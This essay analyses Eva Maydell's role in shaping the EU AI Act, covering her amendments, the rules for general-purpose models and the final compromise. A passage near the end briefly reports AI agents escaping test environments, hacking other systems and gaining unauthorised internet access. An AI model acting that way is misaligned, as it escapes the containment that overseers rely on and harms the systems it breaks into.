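# Eva Maydell on the EU AI Act: proportionate rules and European competitiveness

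## The AI Act and Maydell's first position, 2020–2021

Eva Maydell is a Bulgarian politician who has sat in the European Parliament since 2014. She belongs to the Bulgarian party GERB and, in Parliament, to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group. She supports the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and worked on it from the committee stage to the final negotiations. She argues that Europe needs rules for AI because people will not take up a technology they distrust, and that these rules must be few, clear and affordable because investors and small firms can go elsewhere. The European Innovation Council's *Eva Maydell*, a speaker's biography from 2026, describes her as a third-term member and her group's deputy spokesperson on industry policy. The European Parliament's *Eva Maydell* lists her as a full member of the Industry Committee, a substitute on the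 Economic Committee and vice-chair of the delegation for relations with the United States.

### How the EU made the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each amend the proposal and must then agree on a single text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The two then negotiated in a trilogue, with the Commission as the third party. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* dates their provisional deal to 9 December 2023, after three days of talks, and the law's entry into force to 1 August 2024.

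Committees do most of Parliament's drafting before the full chamber votes. A lead committee appoints a rapporteur, who writes its text and later defends it in the trilogue. Other committees whose field the bill touches can propose amendments in an opinion, which has its own rapporteur. The AI Act had two lead committees. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), their rapporteurs were the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei for the Internal Market Committee and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache for the Civil Liberties Committee.

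The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) lists Maydell as rapporteur for the committee's opinion. She later joined Parliament's negotiating team. Wallace and Newman (2023), in *AI investors will shun Europe*, an article for the news agency MLex, name her and the German member Axel Voss as the EPP's two representatives on the team, with Benifei and Tudorache as lead negotiators. Press reports that call her a "co-rapporteur" are therefore imprecise, as is the photo caption in EuroTech's *Interview with Eva Maydell MEP* (2023) that calls her "Rapporteur on the AI Act". The distinction affects how much of the law can be credited to her, because she could propose wording and negotiate over it for her group, but Benifei and Tudorache were in charge of Parliament's text.

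### Risk levels, duties and sandboxes

The Act takes a risk-based approach, in which duties depend on the harm that a use of AI could do. It bans a few uses, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and treating them worse for a low score. It permits high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, under strict conditions. Chatbots fall under a transparency rule, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds no rules for minimal-risk uses such as spam filters, and the European Commission places the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU at this level. General-purpose models, which can serve many purposes and so fit none of these levels neatly, have separate rules.

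Most of the burden that worries Maydell comes from the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, so a firm that builds CV-sorting software has several duties as its provider before it can sell the product. It must assess and reduce the system's risks, and use data good enough to minimise discriminatory results. The software must keep a log so that its results can be traced, allow human oversight, and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The firm must also write technical documentation for the authorities and clear instructions for the employer who will use the product. After the sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. An amendment of 2026 postponed the start of these duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. Much of the cost is fixed, because a start-up with one product has to write roughly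 the same documentation as a large company, with far fewer people and far less revenue.

Regulatory sandboxes offer such a firm some help. In a sandbox, a company develops, trains, tests and validates its system under a national authority's direct supervision before putting it on the market. The company can find out early what the regulator expects, while changes are still cheap. Wallace and Newman report that Parliament wanted to require governments to set up sandboxes, whereas the governments' own draft left this optional. Parliament prevailed, and the final law requires sandboxes at national level and opens them to small firms and start-ups. Maydell told MLex that she had pushed hard for an article on sandboxes, and they appear in the amendments she drafted in 2022.

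### "Regulation for Innovation"

Maydell had set out her general view before there was a bill to amend, in an interview with the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung (KAS), a German political foundation, and the University of Strathclyde's law school. The published text is undated, but two of her remarks narrow down when the interview took place. She welcomes Parliament's broad support for a report on civil liability and AI, and the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) dates that vote to 20 October 2020. She also says that Bulgaria introduced its programme of school science and technology centres "this year", and the first grants went out in 2020, according to BNT's *Bulgarian government allocates BGN 20 million for modern centres at schools*. The interview therefore dates from roughly the last ten weeks of 2020, about four to six months before the Commission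 published its proposal.

At the start of her second term, Maydell took tutoring on AI, machine learning and governance at Oxford University's internet institute. She was surprised to find that the researchers there wanted to regulate AI "in all its possible deployments". She reasoned that calls for strong regulation usually come either from people who know next to nothing about a subject and fear it, or from people who know it in depth, and the Oxford researchers were clearly in the second group. She still argued for lighter rules, on economic grounds. She said, without giving figures, that Europe had fallen behind in the global technological revolution, as the low use of technology across its economy showed, and that trustworthy AI offered a chance to catch up.

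Maydell called her approach "Regulation for Innovation". She argued that lawmakers should study the opportunities in AI as closely as the dangers, and should find out how people use it before drafting laws. At the time she was the EPP's coordinator on Parliament's special committee on AI, which planned to spend a year consulting the companies that build AI systems and the doctors, drivers, engineers and farmers who use them.

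She also wanted the law to regulate principles instead of a technology. Her example was medicine, which changes all the time but can still be regulated because the principle stays the same: nobody may deploy a vaccine that has not passed its safety requirements. The comparison suggests stricter rules than her slogan does, since medicines face some of the heaviest pre-sale checks of any product. A law on that model would look much like the high-risk level of the AI Act, where the provider must show that a system meets the requirements before selling it. Her example is compatible with strict rules where safety is at stake, but not with a law that singles out one technique and becomes outdated when that technique changes.

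Asked about open-source software in the same interview, Maydell said she was "not a fan of regulating spheres where there is no market failure". A market failure occurs when buyers and sellers, left alone, produce a bad result. She went on to talk about open data, where she saw more opportunities than risks. She did not offer the remark as a test for AI in general, and even as a general test it would leave room for regulation. Economists would count it as a market failure when CV-sorting software wrongly rejects an applicant, because the applicant bears the loss while the employer who chose the software may never notice.

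Some of what she said was her party's line. She said operators of high-risk systems should be strictly liable where there is neither defect nor fault, repeating almost word for word a statement by Voss that the EPP Group (2020) had published on 19 October. She also rejected an EU agency for AI in the group's name, a position she later softened. She said her own view was that existing regulators for consumers, competition, telecoms and data protection should coordinate their work.

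### The argument and its weak joint

Put as premises, the case she made in 2020 runs as follows:

1. People adopt a technology fully only if they trust it.
2. Trust in AI requires standards and safeguards.
3. If Europe's standard is too restrictive, Europe will not realise the potential of AI.
4. If Europe's standard is too restrictive, the rest of the world will not accept it, and it will not become the global standard.
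5. So Europe should regulate AI, but carefully and within limits.

Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to have rules, and 3 and 4 are reasons to keep them light. Someone who wanted twice as many duties as Maydell could accept all four, because the argument sets no threshold for "too restrictive". That omission is forgivable in an interview given before the Commission had proposed anything, but the real dispute came later, when she had to say which duties she would cut. Without a threshold, premise 3 is close to true by definition. Premise 4 is a prediction about other countries, and there is now some evidence to set against it.

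### Do strict rules travel?

The prediction goes against the well-known theory of the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules through the size of the EU market. A company that needs the European market and does not want to run two versions of its product follows the European rule everywhere. Foreign governments may then copy the rule. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law of 2016, which spread even though it was strict. The Council of the EU hopes that the AI Act could set a global standard in the same way. On this theory, strictness does not stop a rule from spreading, because companies can apply it abroad even if no foreign government adopts it.

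*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) relays the argument that compliance with the AI Act may be easier to divide by market than compliance with the GDPR. The GDPR made firms rebuild the systems that store and process data, and after that, keeping a weaker version for other countries saved them nothing. With AI, a provider can offer the same model everywhere, giving European customers the full documentation and everyone else the minimum. The counter-argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, which is expensive to customise for each market.

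This suggests that Maydell was right about some duties and wrong about others. When a firm can limit compliance to Europe, a heavier burden gives it more reason to do so, which makes the rule less likely to spread abroad. Documentation and risk assessments, which make up much of the high-risk regime, are duties of this kind. But a strict rule can still spread if it requires firms to change the product itself.

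The evidence on companies is mixed. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports an analysis by the Thomson Reuters Foundation of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the firms that cite the Act in their disclosures, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation calls the effect visible and significant but "not yet broad-based". Many of these non-EU firms may simply sell in Europe, where they have to comply, and a mention is weak evidence of what a company does in other markets. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers of chatbot models still use the GDPR's vocabulary in their privacy policies, as one would expect in such documents, and that only Mistral, a French company, referred to the AI Act, in a supplementary document.

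Vietnam is the clearest case of a government borrowing from the EU's AI Act. Its AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 with risk classes similar to the EU's, and Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls it "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". Other countries have been more selective. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* describes South Korea's law of January 2025 as a mix of transparency and safety requirements with support for industry, and Japan's law of May 2025 as light-touch. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, a 2025 survey, found few imitators apart from Peru, and similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil.

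Schwab and colleagues give the broadest count, though it covers only provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, which the 2020 interview did not discuss. Of the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, including the EU, sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction placed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Governments have been far more willing to address the subjects that the EU regulates than to adopt binding duties, which is roughly what one would expect from Maydell's premise.

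Strictness may not have put them off. Most of these countries would be regulating models built abroad, by companies they can neither license nor tax. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports concerns that EU-style rules suit poorer countries badly, partly because those countries lack the capacity to enforce them. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from an American think tank critical of EU technology rules, argues that the problem is the reverse: countries feel compelled to adopt Europe's strict rules to keep access to its market, and GDPR-style laws have reduced their innovation. If that is right, premise 4 fails for data protection, because other countries adopted a restrictive standard despite the harm it did them.

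Maydell later put less weight on other countries copying the Act. In September 2023 she told MLex that it could be a "global standard", but that it made sense only with international cooperation, and that if democracies did not set the rules together, China would set very different ones. Ben Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, examines a similar possibility in *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025). He contrasts the Brussels effect with a theory in which the Act is one approach among several, and its exchange with the others is cooperative and open-ended. The Act's strict rules for high-risk systems have had little chance to persuade or deter anyone by example, since no provider has yet had to comply with them.

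## Her proposed amendments to the AI Act, 2022

In 2020 Maydell did not say which duties would make Europe's standard too restrictive. She had to be specific once the Industry Committee made her its rapporteur on 11 January 2022. Seven weeks later she tabled a draft opinion with 126 amendments. She kept all the main duties for high-risk systems, but most of her changes would either take some systems out of the high-risk group or lower the standard a firm must meet in performing a duty.

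In *The best way to regulate artificial intelligence*, an article for The Parliament Magazine that April, Maydell (2022) welcomed the Commission's proposal and above all its risk-based approach. She objected to people who were "prohibiting AI by fear mongering", and said Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, had told her that lawmakers needed transparency and clear guidelines instead of bans. She opposed only further bans. The approach she praised includes some prohibitions, and none of her amendments changes Article 5, which contains them. Her main complaint was that the proposal placed many obligations on companies but gave them, and start-ups in particular, too little help in return, which she thought undermined its legitimacy.

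### The definition of AI

The Commission defined an AI system as software that is built with a technique listed in Annex I and generates "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Maydell replaced this with the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies: a "machine-based system" that operates with varying levels of autonomy and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. She argued that businesses should not have to work with different definitions inside and outside the EU, and that the Act could not become a global standard if it alienated Europe's allies.

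She also called her version narrower, which is doubtful. Under the Commission's text, software counted as AI only if its maker had used a listed technique. Her wording was only that a system "can be developed with" such a technique, so using one was not required. A spreadsheet that forecasts sales might therefore count, since it arguably makes predictions for a human objective. She did trim the list itself, changing "statistical approaches" to "statistical approaches to learning and inference".

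The draft clearly narrowed the law's scope in one place, by using the OECD's definition of AI, which did not then mention "content". A system that only writes text or draws pictures might therefore have fallen outside the law, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. This looks like an accident, because elsewhere in the draft Maydell counted audio and video generation as functions of AI. The committee restored "content" in June.

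The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued in *A milestone in the AI Act negotiations* for keeping a broad definition of AI, so that the Act would cover every system that significantly affects people's lives. It was commenting on the lead committees' draft, not on Maydell's. The final Act follows the OECD's definition, which the OECD revised in November 2023, adding "content". Maydell had asked lawmakers to adopt any such revision made before they finished.

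### Which systems count as high-risk

Under the Commission's proposal, a use was high-risk if Annex III listed it. Maydell's amendment would also have required the use to pose a risk to health and safety or to the "fundamental rights of users". In the proposal, the "user" of recruitment software is the employer who operates it, so her test, read literally, protects the employer's rights rather than the job applicant's. A court would probably have read it more sensibly, but a small firm would have needed a lawyer to know that.

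The condition also works against the legal certainty she wanted, because firms have to argue about risk instead of just looking up a list. In 2021 the Commission had considered letting providers assess risk themselves, but rejected the idea because firms would face more uncertainty and higher costs in working out whether the rules applied to them.

Maydell proposed tightening the text with a rule for doubtful cases. If a system's classification was uncertain, its provider would have had to treat it as high-risk whenever it posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. She set no minimum level for that risk, so few of the uses in Annex III would have avoided the high-risk classification. The final Act is more lenient and exempts a listed system if the risk is not "significant".

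### Duties that a small firm could meet

The Commission's proposal required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No large collection of CVs meets that standard, since applicants get dates wrong and leave jobs out. Maydell asked instead for "best efforts" to ensure that data are relevant, representative, and vetted for errors and completeness in line with industry standards. She argued that flawless data are not feasible, that promising them would give buyers a false sense of a system's reliability, and that data with gaps can still be valuable.

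These are good reasons to drop "free of errors" and "complete", but not to relax "representative", as her wording also does. A firm can check whether its data include enough women or older applicants, and failing to do so is one of the main reasons recruitment software discriminates. Under a duty of best efforts, a firm would comply even if it tried to make its data representative and failed.

Her change to the rule on human oversight is easier to defend. The Commission wanted the people who supervise a system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. Maydell replaced "fully" with "sufficiently". She said a supervisor has to understand a system well enough to notice when it goes wrong. She added that a company with few employees could not always explain every detail of a machine-learning process, which is also true of large companies.

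Maydell's amendments would have let small firms replace the technical documentation that the Act prescribes with "any equivalent documentation meeting the same objectives", provided the national authority approved. The Commission had put data failures in the same fine bracket as banned practices, with a maximum of €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. Maydell proposed moving them to the general bracket of €20 million or 4%. Either maximum would ruin a start-up, so start-ups may have gained more from a smaller amendment that gave small firms a month to complete missing information before an authority could fine them for it.

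The headline of Europe.Table's *AI* (2022), a news report of 9 March, was that she "wants to weaken requirements". That is accurate for data, documentation and fines, and she defended the changes by arguing that the original requirements were unworkable. Her amendments also let authorities access source code only after they had exhausted every other route.

The headline does not fit other parts of the draft well. Anyone who published a deepfake would have had to disclose it "clearly and explicitly", not in the small print. Employers and other users would have had to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Maydell also wanted the Commission to consider a system's autonomy and general capabilities when deciding whether to add new uses to Annex III, but also to weigh the benefits.

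Her amendment on logs is harder to classify as stricter or looser than the Commission's text. The Commission wanted firms to keep logs for an "appropriate" period, and Maydell proposed a minimum of six months, which gives investigators something definite to rely on. But she justified the change by the cost and environmental impact of storing data, and six months is a reduction if the "appropriate" period would have been two years.

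Some of the drafting was careless. As printed, one amendment replaces the public database of high-risk systems with a database of general-purpose ones. Another removes the presumption that a system built to harmonised standards complies with the Act, and replaces it with a sentence about small firms' role in writing those standards. Maydell mentions neither deletion in her justifications, and the second would have removed one of the simplest ways for small firms to comply. The committee's final version contains neither change.

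### What compliance would cost

The compliance costs in her draft contain misprints, such as "7 0000 EUR". The Commission's impact assessment, which she cited, estimated €6,000–7,000 for meeting the requirements and €3,000–7,500 for a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets them. The total is €9,000–14,500, or about 5–9% of the €170,000 that the Commission took as the average cost of developing an AI system. Maydell's total starts at €9,500, apparently because she read €3,000 as €3,500.

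Many firms would not have paid both sums. The second covers a review by an outside body, but the proposal let providers of recruitment software check their own systems, so they would have paid only €6,000–7,000 per system. For a business with fewer than ten employees, that is still 9–10% of the value it adds in an average year, according to the Commission's figures.

Her total omits a much larger cost, that of the quality management system that providers of high-risk systems also need. This is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), from the think tank that led the study behind the Commission's estimates, estimates that a new system costs €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost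 out because most companies that make AI already have such a system, and they thought counting it would be "misleading".

Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to ITIF, did include this cost, and estimated up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. CEPS called that too high, because only a firm starting from nothing pays the full price, and its later products cost less. But new start-ups often do start from nothing, and Maydell was speaking for start-ups. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act*, warned readers to treat the Commission's assessment and the supporting study as separate sources, because the Commission had excluded some categories of cost. Maydell used the Commission's figures and so understated her case. For a firm without a quality management system, setting one up would cost at least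 13 times her total.

The number of firms that would pay was also disputed. CEPS assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected 5–15%. In the same month as Maydell's draft, Voss (2022) questioned the 10% figure in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* because he thought the definition of high-risk was too broad. He asked for a substitute assessment. Under Maydell's own modest proposals, the Commission would monitor small firms' costs, governments would direct existing funds towards lowering them, and assessment fees would take account of market demand as well as a firm's size.

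### One small firm under three texts

A five-person firm might make software that reads CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and gives the employer a ranked shortlist. The Commission's proposal classed such software as high-risk because Annex III covered AI for recruitment, including "screening or filtering applications". This classification applied whether or not the employer followed the ranking.

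Maydell limited the entry to systems "intended for the sole purpose of recruitment or selection", and kept screening and filtering as examples. Yet she wrote in her justification that screening CVs against "very generic job requirements" carries a different level of risk from making the final decision to hire or fire someone. If she meant to exempt simple screening tools, her wording did not do so. The five-person firm's software would have remained high-risk, because it is intended only for recruitment and could discriminate. The firm would have had easier standards to meet for its data and documents, but the same list of duties.

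A large company might build the same scoring into a personnel package that also handles payroll, training and holidays. Recruitment would then no longer be the package's sole purpose. A regulator could argue that the scoring module is an AI system in its own right, or invoke Maydell's rule on doubtful cases. The company would answer that the provider defines what its product is for, and that the words "sole purpose" leave no doubt to resolve. If the company won, only the small specialist would bear the costs, which is the reverse of what Maydell wanted.

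The final Act has no "sole purpose" test. Its entry on recruitment covers targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Article 6 exempts a system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, as the Spanish firm Cuatrecasas points out. In EU data protection law, profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, and the law lists performance at work as one example of what may be evaluated.

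Our five-person firm therefore almost certainly stays in the high-risk group. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support this conclusion. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, they classify a tool that scores or ranks candidates from their CVs as high-risk when its scores are the primary input for the decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, writes that the tool is still high-risk when a human makes the final choice, if it materially influences that choice.

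A tool that only finds duplicate applications could leave the high-risk group, but its provider would still have to document why the exception applies and register the system, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains. Lawmakers thus accepted Maydell's idea that being on the list should not automatically make a system high-risk. They distinguished tools that assist a decision from tools that shape it, much as her justification had, although the wording of her amendment had not.

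### What survived

The committee adopted its opinion on 14 June 2022 by 61 votes to 2. Agence Europe's *Eva Maydell’s opinion report on artificial intelligence adopted in European Parliament committee* (2022) highlighted the OECD definition, the exemption for research and the "more realistic" data requirements. Marc Botenga and Marisa Matias of The Left voted against, and the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) does not give their reasons. All the Greens present voted in favour.

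By then the opinion had shrunk to 83 amendments, and many of the contentious ones were gone, including every proposed change to Annex III. The documents contain no explanation. The amendments may have been dropped because of opposition, or because the lead committees were responsible for most of the high-risk rules.

| Subject | Maydell's draft, March 2022 | Committee's opinion, June 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
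|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | OECD wording, without "content" | OECD-based, with "content" | Revised OECD wording, with "content" |
| Annex III | Listed use must also pose a risk | No amendment | Exit for listed uses without significant risk |
| Recruitment | "Sole purpose" only | No amendment | No "sole purpose" test |
| Training data | "Best efforts" | "Best possible efforts" | "Sufficiently representative"; error-free "to the best extent possible" |
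| Human oversight | "Sufficiently" understand | No amendment | "Properly" understand |
| Small firms' documents | Equivalent documents, with approval | No amendment | Simplified form |
| Maximum fine for data failures | €20 million or 4% of turnover | No amendment | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Logs | At least six months | No amendment | At least six months |
| Deepfakes | "Clearly and explicitly" disclose | Definition only | Clear labelling |
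| Sandboxes | EU programme, run by the Commission | EU work programme, with a larger national role | National sandboxes |

On several points, the final Act moved towards Maydell's position even though her own committee had not adopted her amendment. This is weak evidence of her influence, because the Council and the lead committees were rewriting the same articles. The final text relaxes the demand for error-free training data, but avoids the flaw in Maydell's amendment by keeping a firmer requirement that the data be representative.

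Her best claim to credit is the research exemption. The Commission's proposal did not mention research, presumably because it applied only to products on the market. Maydell added an explicit exemption for research and development that did not lead to a product. The committee added a second exemption for systems built solely for scientific research, and the final Act has a very similar clause. She told EuroTech in 2023 that her committee had been the first to adopt such language, and acknowledged that the Council had made similar changes.

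She had less success with sandboxes, which she counted among her biggest priorities. In her article she called the Commission's version "too cumbersome", and in her draft she proposed a single EU programme with common minimum principles, so that companies could not simply choose the most lenient country. Participants would also have had access to testing facilities, help with standards and certification, and lists of investors. But her plan made the Commission a supervisor alongside the national authorities, which would not obviously have made the scheme less cumbersome.

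The committee kept the programme but gave national authorities the lead in setting up sandboxes. It also said that making sandboxes obligatory would be "desirable" as a next step. The final Act made them obligatory but left them to the member states, so the help a start-up gets depends largely on its national regulator.

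## General-purpose AI and the final compromise, 2023–2024

Maydell's March 2022 draft also dealt with AI systems that have no specific intended use. Annex III lists uses, so a language model that can translate, write recipes or sort CVs does not obviously belong on it. She proposed a new Article 28a, under which selling such a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it within the Act. The duties would begin only when someone gave the system a regulated purpose, and they would fall on that person.

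### Article 28a

If the five-person firm had built its CV software on a large developer's language model, Article 28a would have made the firm the provider, with every high-risk duty, even if it had not modified the model. The developer would have had to register its system in an EU database and give customers some technical help. Maydell's wording also covered anyone who "uses" a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose, so an employer who pasted applications into a chatbot and asked for a shortlist would have become a provider.

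Her main reason was that the high-risk duties depend on a system's "intended purpose". Accuracy must be appropriate to that purpose, and the training data must suit the people the system will be used on. A developer that does not know whether its model will rank job applicants or summarise football matches cannot say which errors matter. Maydell added that European businesses needed the exemption to compete, and that regulation could stifle an industry that was still maturing.

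The developer therefore cannot perform those duties, but the buyer may not be able to either. Suppose the model has learned from its training text to rate women lower for engineering jobs. The five-person firm can test for this and correct some of the results, but it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. The developer can do both, but Article 28a would not have required it to do either. All its other customers would have bought a model with the same flaw, and each would have had to find it separately.

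Maydell wrote that the burden should not fall "solely on SMEs and start-ups", and she drafted an article under which developers "shall work with" their customers. Although that wording creates a duty, she treated cooperation as optional in her justification, in the draft published by the European Parliament. There she wrote that she "does not go as far as to mandate such an exchange" and left it to market principles and the protection of trade secrets. A small firm has little bargaining power in that market.

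Article 28a was Maydell's own proposal. The Industry Committee adopted neither the article nor its accompanying recital, and its June 2022 opinion, as published by the European Parliament, contains no amendments between Articles 15 and 40. The closest provision in the opinion lets a provider rely on a supplier's assurances about how it collected and prepared data. That would have reduced the small firm's paperwork but not made its software fairer.

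### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023, Parliament adopted a position that would have required developers of foundation models, the large models on which other firms build, to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them before selling them. These duties would have applied regardless of how customers intended to use the models.

Maydell defended the new rules in July 2023, telling EuroTech that many of the breakthroughs had come after the Commission's proposal and that Parliament had struck the balance well. She also warned against playing "whack-a-mole" or just regulating the "next big thing". She wanted the law to rest on general mechanisms such as data checks, risk assessments and transparency.

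Maydell's position changed less than it seems, even though the rules for foundation models were adopted seven months after ChatGPT came out and look a lot like regulation of the next big thing. In 2022 she had argued that duties defined by a purpose cannot apply to a model that has none. That argument still allowed other kinds of duties, such as testing what the model can do. She did give up the argument that the industry was too young to regulate.

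### Who would enforce a pause?

EuroTech also asked Maydell about the March 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many AI researchers called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. She sympathised with some of its concerns but found it too alarmist, and she thought a pause was unrealistic: "How would it be enforced? By who?" Her more important objection was that lawmakers should reduce risks instead of stopping development. She saw merit in the call for reflection, and wanted industry, researchers and civil society to discuss the technology together.

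The signatories' answer to "by who" was that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. They said much less about how a government would do this, particularly when the training takes place in another country.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping is therefore technically feasible if a company wants to do it. But OpenAI chose when to pause and resume, the pause lasted eleven days, and its competitors were free to carry on.

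A pause that binds every lab is harder. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026, and Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. But competitors who agree to hold back may be breaking antitrust law. Chatbot subscribers sued four companies on that ground within weeks, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

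Amodei (November 2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would give the job to government. He proposes evaluators inside the labs, official power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause, as Maydell did. His plan is a serious answer to her question, but it would need legislation and would not bind labs in countries that declined to adopt it.

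Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers could keep a model out of Europe, but they could not easily stop a company from training it in California.

The Act's rules may not cover testing inside AI labs. Maydell had pressed for a research exemption, and by 2023 Parliament's version covered "research, testing and development" before a product's release. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, some lawyers argued that the final Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, a clause that Maydell defended with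 university researchers in mind also exempts the largest AI companies at a dangerous stage of their work.

### Investors and a central regulator

In September 2023, while she was negotiating the final text, Maydell warned Wallace and Newman that if Europe isolated itself in pursuit of "the perfect rules", they could become "so burdensome or so uninviting for investors" that those already in Europe would leave and others would not come. She still wanted a law because she feared that China would otherwise set the standards, but she wanted it light enough to keep and attract investors.

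Maydell now had Parliament's text, but she did not name a duty that would drive investors away, so her warning gives little idea of what she would have cut. She mostly praised the text, saying that its sandboxes and its exemptions for research and open-source software would help innovation.

In 2020 Maydell told KAS that her party opposed an AI agency. She had since moved away from that position on enforcement, and now said that the technology's speed and effects had changed and that "it might make sense" to move towards an AI Office. She expected national authorities to handle some tasks and Brussels to handle others.

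Parliament's proposed AI Office was a modest step. It would have issued guidance and coordinated cross-border investigations, which is close to the coordination among national regulators that Maydell had personally favoured in 2020. The office the EU eventually created within the Commission has a stronger role because it supervises general-purpose models directly. This makes practical sense, since the same model is sold in all 27 member states and few national regulators could afford the specialists and computing power to test it. A single supervisor also spares companies from having to follow 27 interpretations of the same rule, which serves Maydell's aim of legal certainty.

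### What the December 2023 deal required

The negotiators reached their deal after 38 hours of talks, which Commissioner Thierry Breton later described to Parliament as the longest trilogue in the EU's history. France, Germany and Italy had proposed leaving foundation models to self-regulation through codes of conduct, and Maydell's Article 28a had also relied on such codes. The deal went further and gave developers binding duties at two levels.

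Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. It must also give firms that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

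The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

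6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

With 15 trillion training tokens, the model is just below the threshold, and with 17 trillion it would be just above. Developers can calculate this before training starts, which is good for legal certainty, but a model does not suddenly become dangerous between those two figures. Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can place a smaller model in the systemic-risk tier.

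The final Act kept part of Article 28a's approach. A firm that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one still becomes the provider and carries the high-risk duties. But the model's developer now has duties too, including providing the documentation that Maydell had left to the market. The five-person firm still cannot retrain the model, but it has a legal right to information about it, so the compromise treats the firm better than her own draft would have.

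### Her verdict in March 2024

When Parliament debated the final text on 12 March 2024, Maydell spoke for the Industry Committee. She described a vision of AI that was more democratic and safe and, she hoped, more competitive, "if it's done right." According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), she asked for legal certainty, an active European role in the G7, the OECD and the UN, and investment in AI excellence.

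Her party colleague Voss spoke next and was much harsher. He said the law would suit a leading AI nation, which the EU was not, and warned against turning the Union into the world's parking-ticket office. He also complained of unclear wording and overlaps with other laws. Parliament adopted the text the following day by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

In *How to govern the unknown*, an interview with Nover for the news outlet GZERO Media, Maydell said she had fought hard to keep innovation a strong feature of the Act, but that "the proof of the pudding is in the eating". She said lawmakers who have to regulate the unknown should "stick to principles rather than over-prescription wherever possible". She thought the Act's long-term success would depend on the AI Office and on the guidance businesses received. She said the Act was "not a silver bullet", and she wanted the EU to turn to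 cutting red tape and removing friction between its digital laws.

She also defended the Act as adaptable. In KAS's *AI could be a game changer for strengthening Europe's security*, an interview from before the June 2024 European elections, she said the negotiators had intentionally left room for targeted amendments on systemic risk. The Commission can change the computing threshold without reopening the law.

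### Is the law based on risk?

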